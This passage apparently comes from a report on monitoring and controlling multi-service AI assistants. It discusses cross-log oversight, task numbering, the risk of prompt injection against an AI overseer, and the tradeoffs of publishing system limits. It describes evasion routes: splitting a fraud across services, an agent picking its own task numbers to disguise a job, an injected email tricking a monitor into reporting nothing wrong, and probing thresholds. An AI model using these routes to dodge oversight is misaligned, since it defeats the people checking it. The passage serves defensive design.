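Each entry is ordinary on its own, but together they show that somebody is planning a surprise party for Dana and that the budget review is invented. The messaging service can't detect this because it has no access to the calendar or the cake order. A fraud could be split up in the same way, and a service that would refuse to help with the whole plan might carry out its own part.

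Someone therefore has to watch the whole system, which requires connecting the logs. If each of the four services handles 200 requests a day, there are 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways to choose one entry from each log. If the assistant attaches the same task number to every request it makes for a job, the overseer has only 200 groups to examine. The host software has to supply the number, because an agent that chose its own could make one job look like four.

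Some security measures deliberately withhold information from individual models, which makes this problem worse. CaMeL keeps untrusted text from the model that plans, and SPA keeps the plan from the model that reads untrusted text, so neither model can compare the plan with the text. Drexler also warned that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and called for more study of how to avoid this.

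An overseer who can read every log can see a lot of private information, which creates a new target for thieves. The company can reduce this risk by first showing the overseer only task numbers and service names, and revealing the messages only when a combination looks odd. If the overseer is an AI, it should have no tools for acting on what it reads, because a stranger's email in the logs could contain instructions for it. Such an email might still trick it into reporting that nothing is wrong.

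### Publishing the limits

Customers and outside auditors usually can't read a company's logs, but they can use what it publishes about its system's limits. If the company announces that its email assistant never asks anyone to change bank details, a customer who receives such a request in the assistant's name knows that something is wrong, whether a fraudster or the assistant sent it. An auditor also has a specific claim to test. A pharmacist who knows that Nolla's AI treats only acne has good reason to question a painkiller prescription from it.

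Attackers can also read the announcement, learn which requests would fail, and concentrate on what the assistant can still do. Exact thresholds are even more useful to them. If the company reveals that a person reviews every refund over $500, a thief will ask for $499 to avoid the review.

The risk depends on how the limit works. If the host software contains no tool for making payments, knowing this doesn't help an attacker make a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include "open design", the principle that protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. A limit that relies on a model recognizing bad requests is more fragile, because someone who knows how the model recognizes them can try to avoid detection.

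Detailed knowledge of a network's internal workings can help attackers in the same way. Gao and colleagues discovered the long-list trick by studying a sparse model, but it also worked on dense models of similar ability. Herbst and colleagues warn that tools for locating skills could help someone bypass a model's safety behaviour or extract a particular capability. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, because attackers can examine their internals directly. A company can tell the public what its system cannot do, and give the thresholds and details of its classifiers only to auditors who need them.
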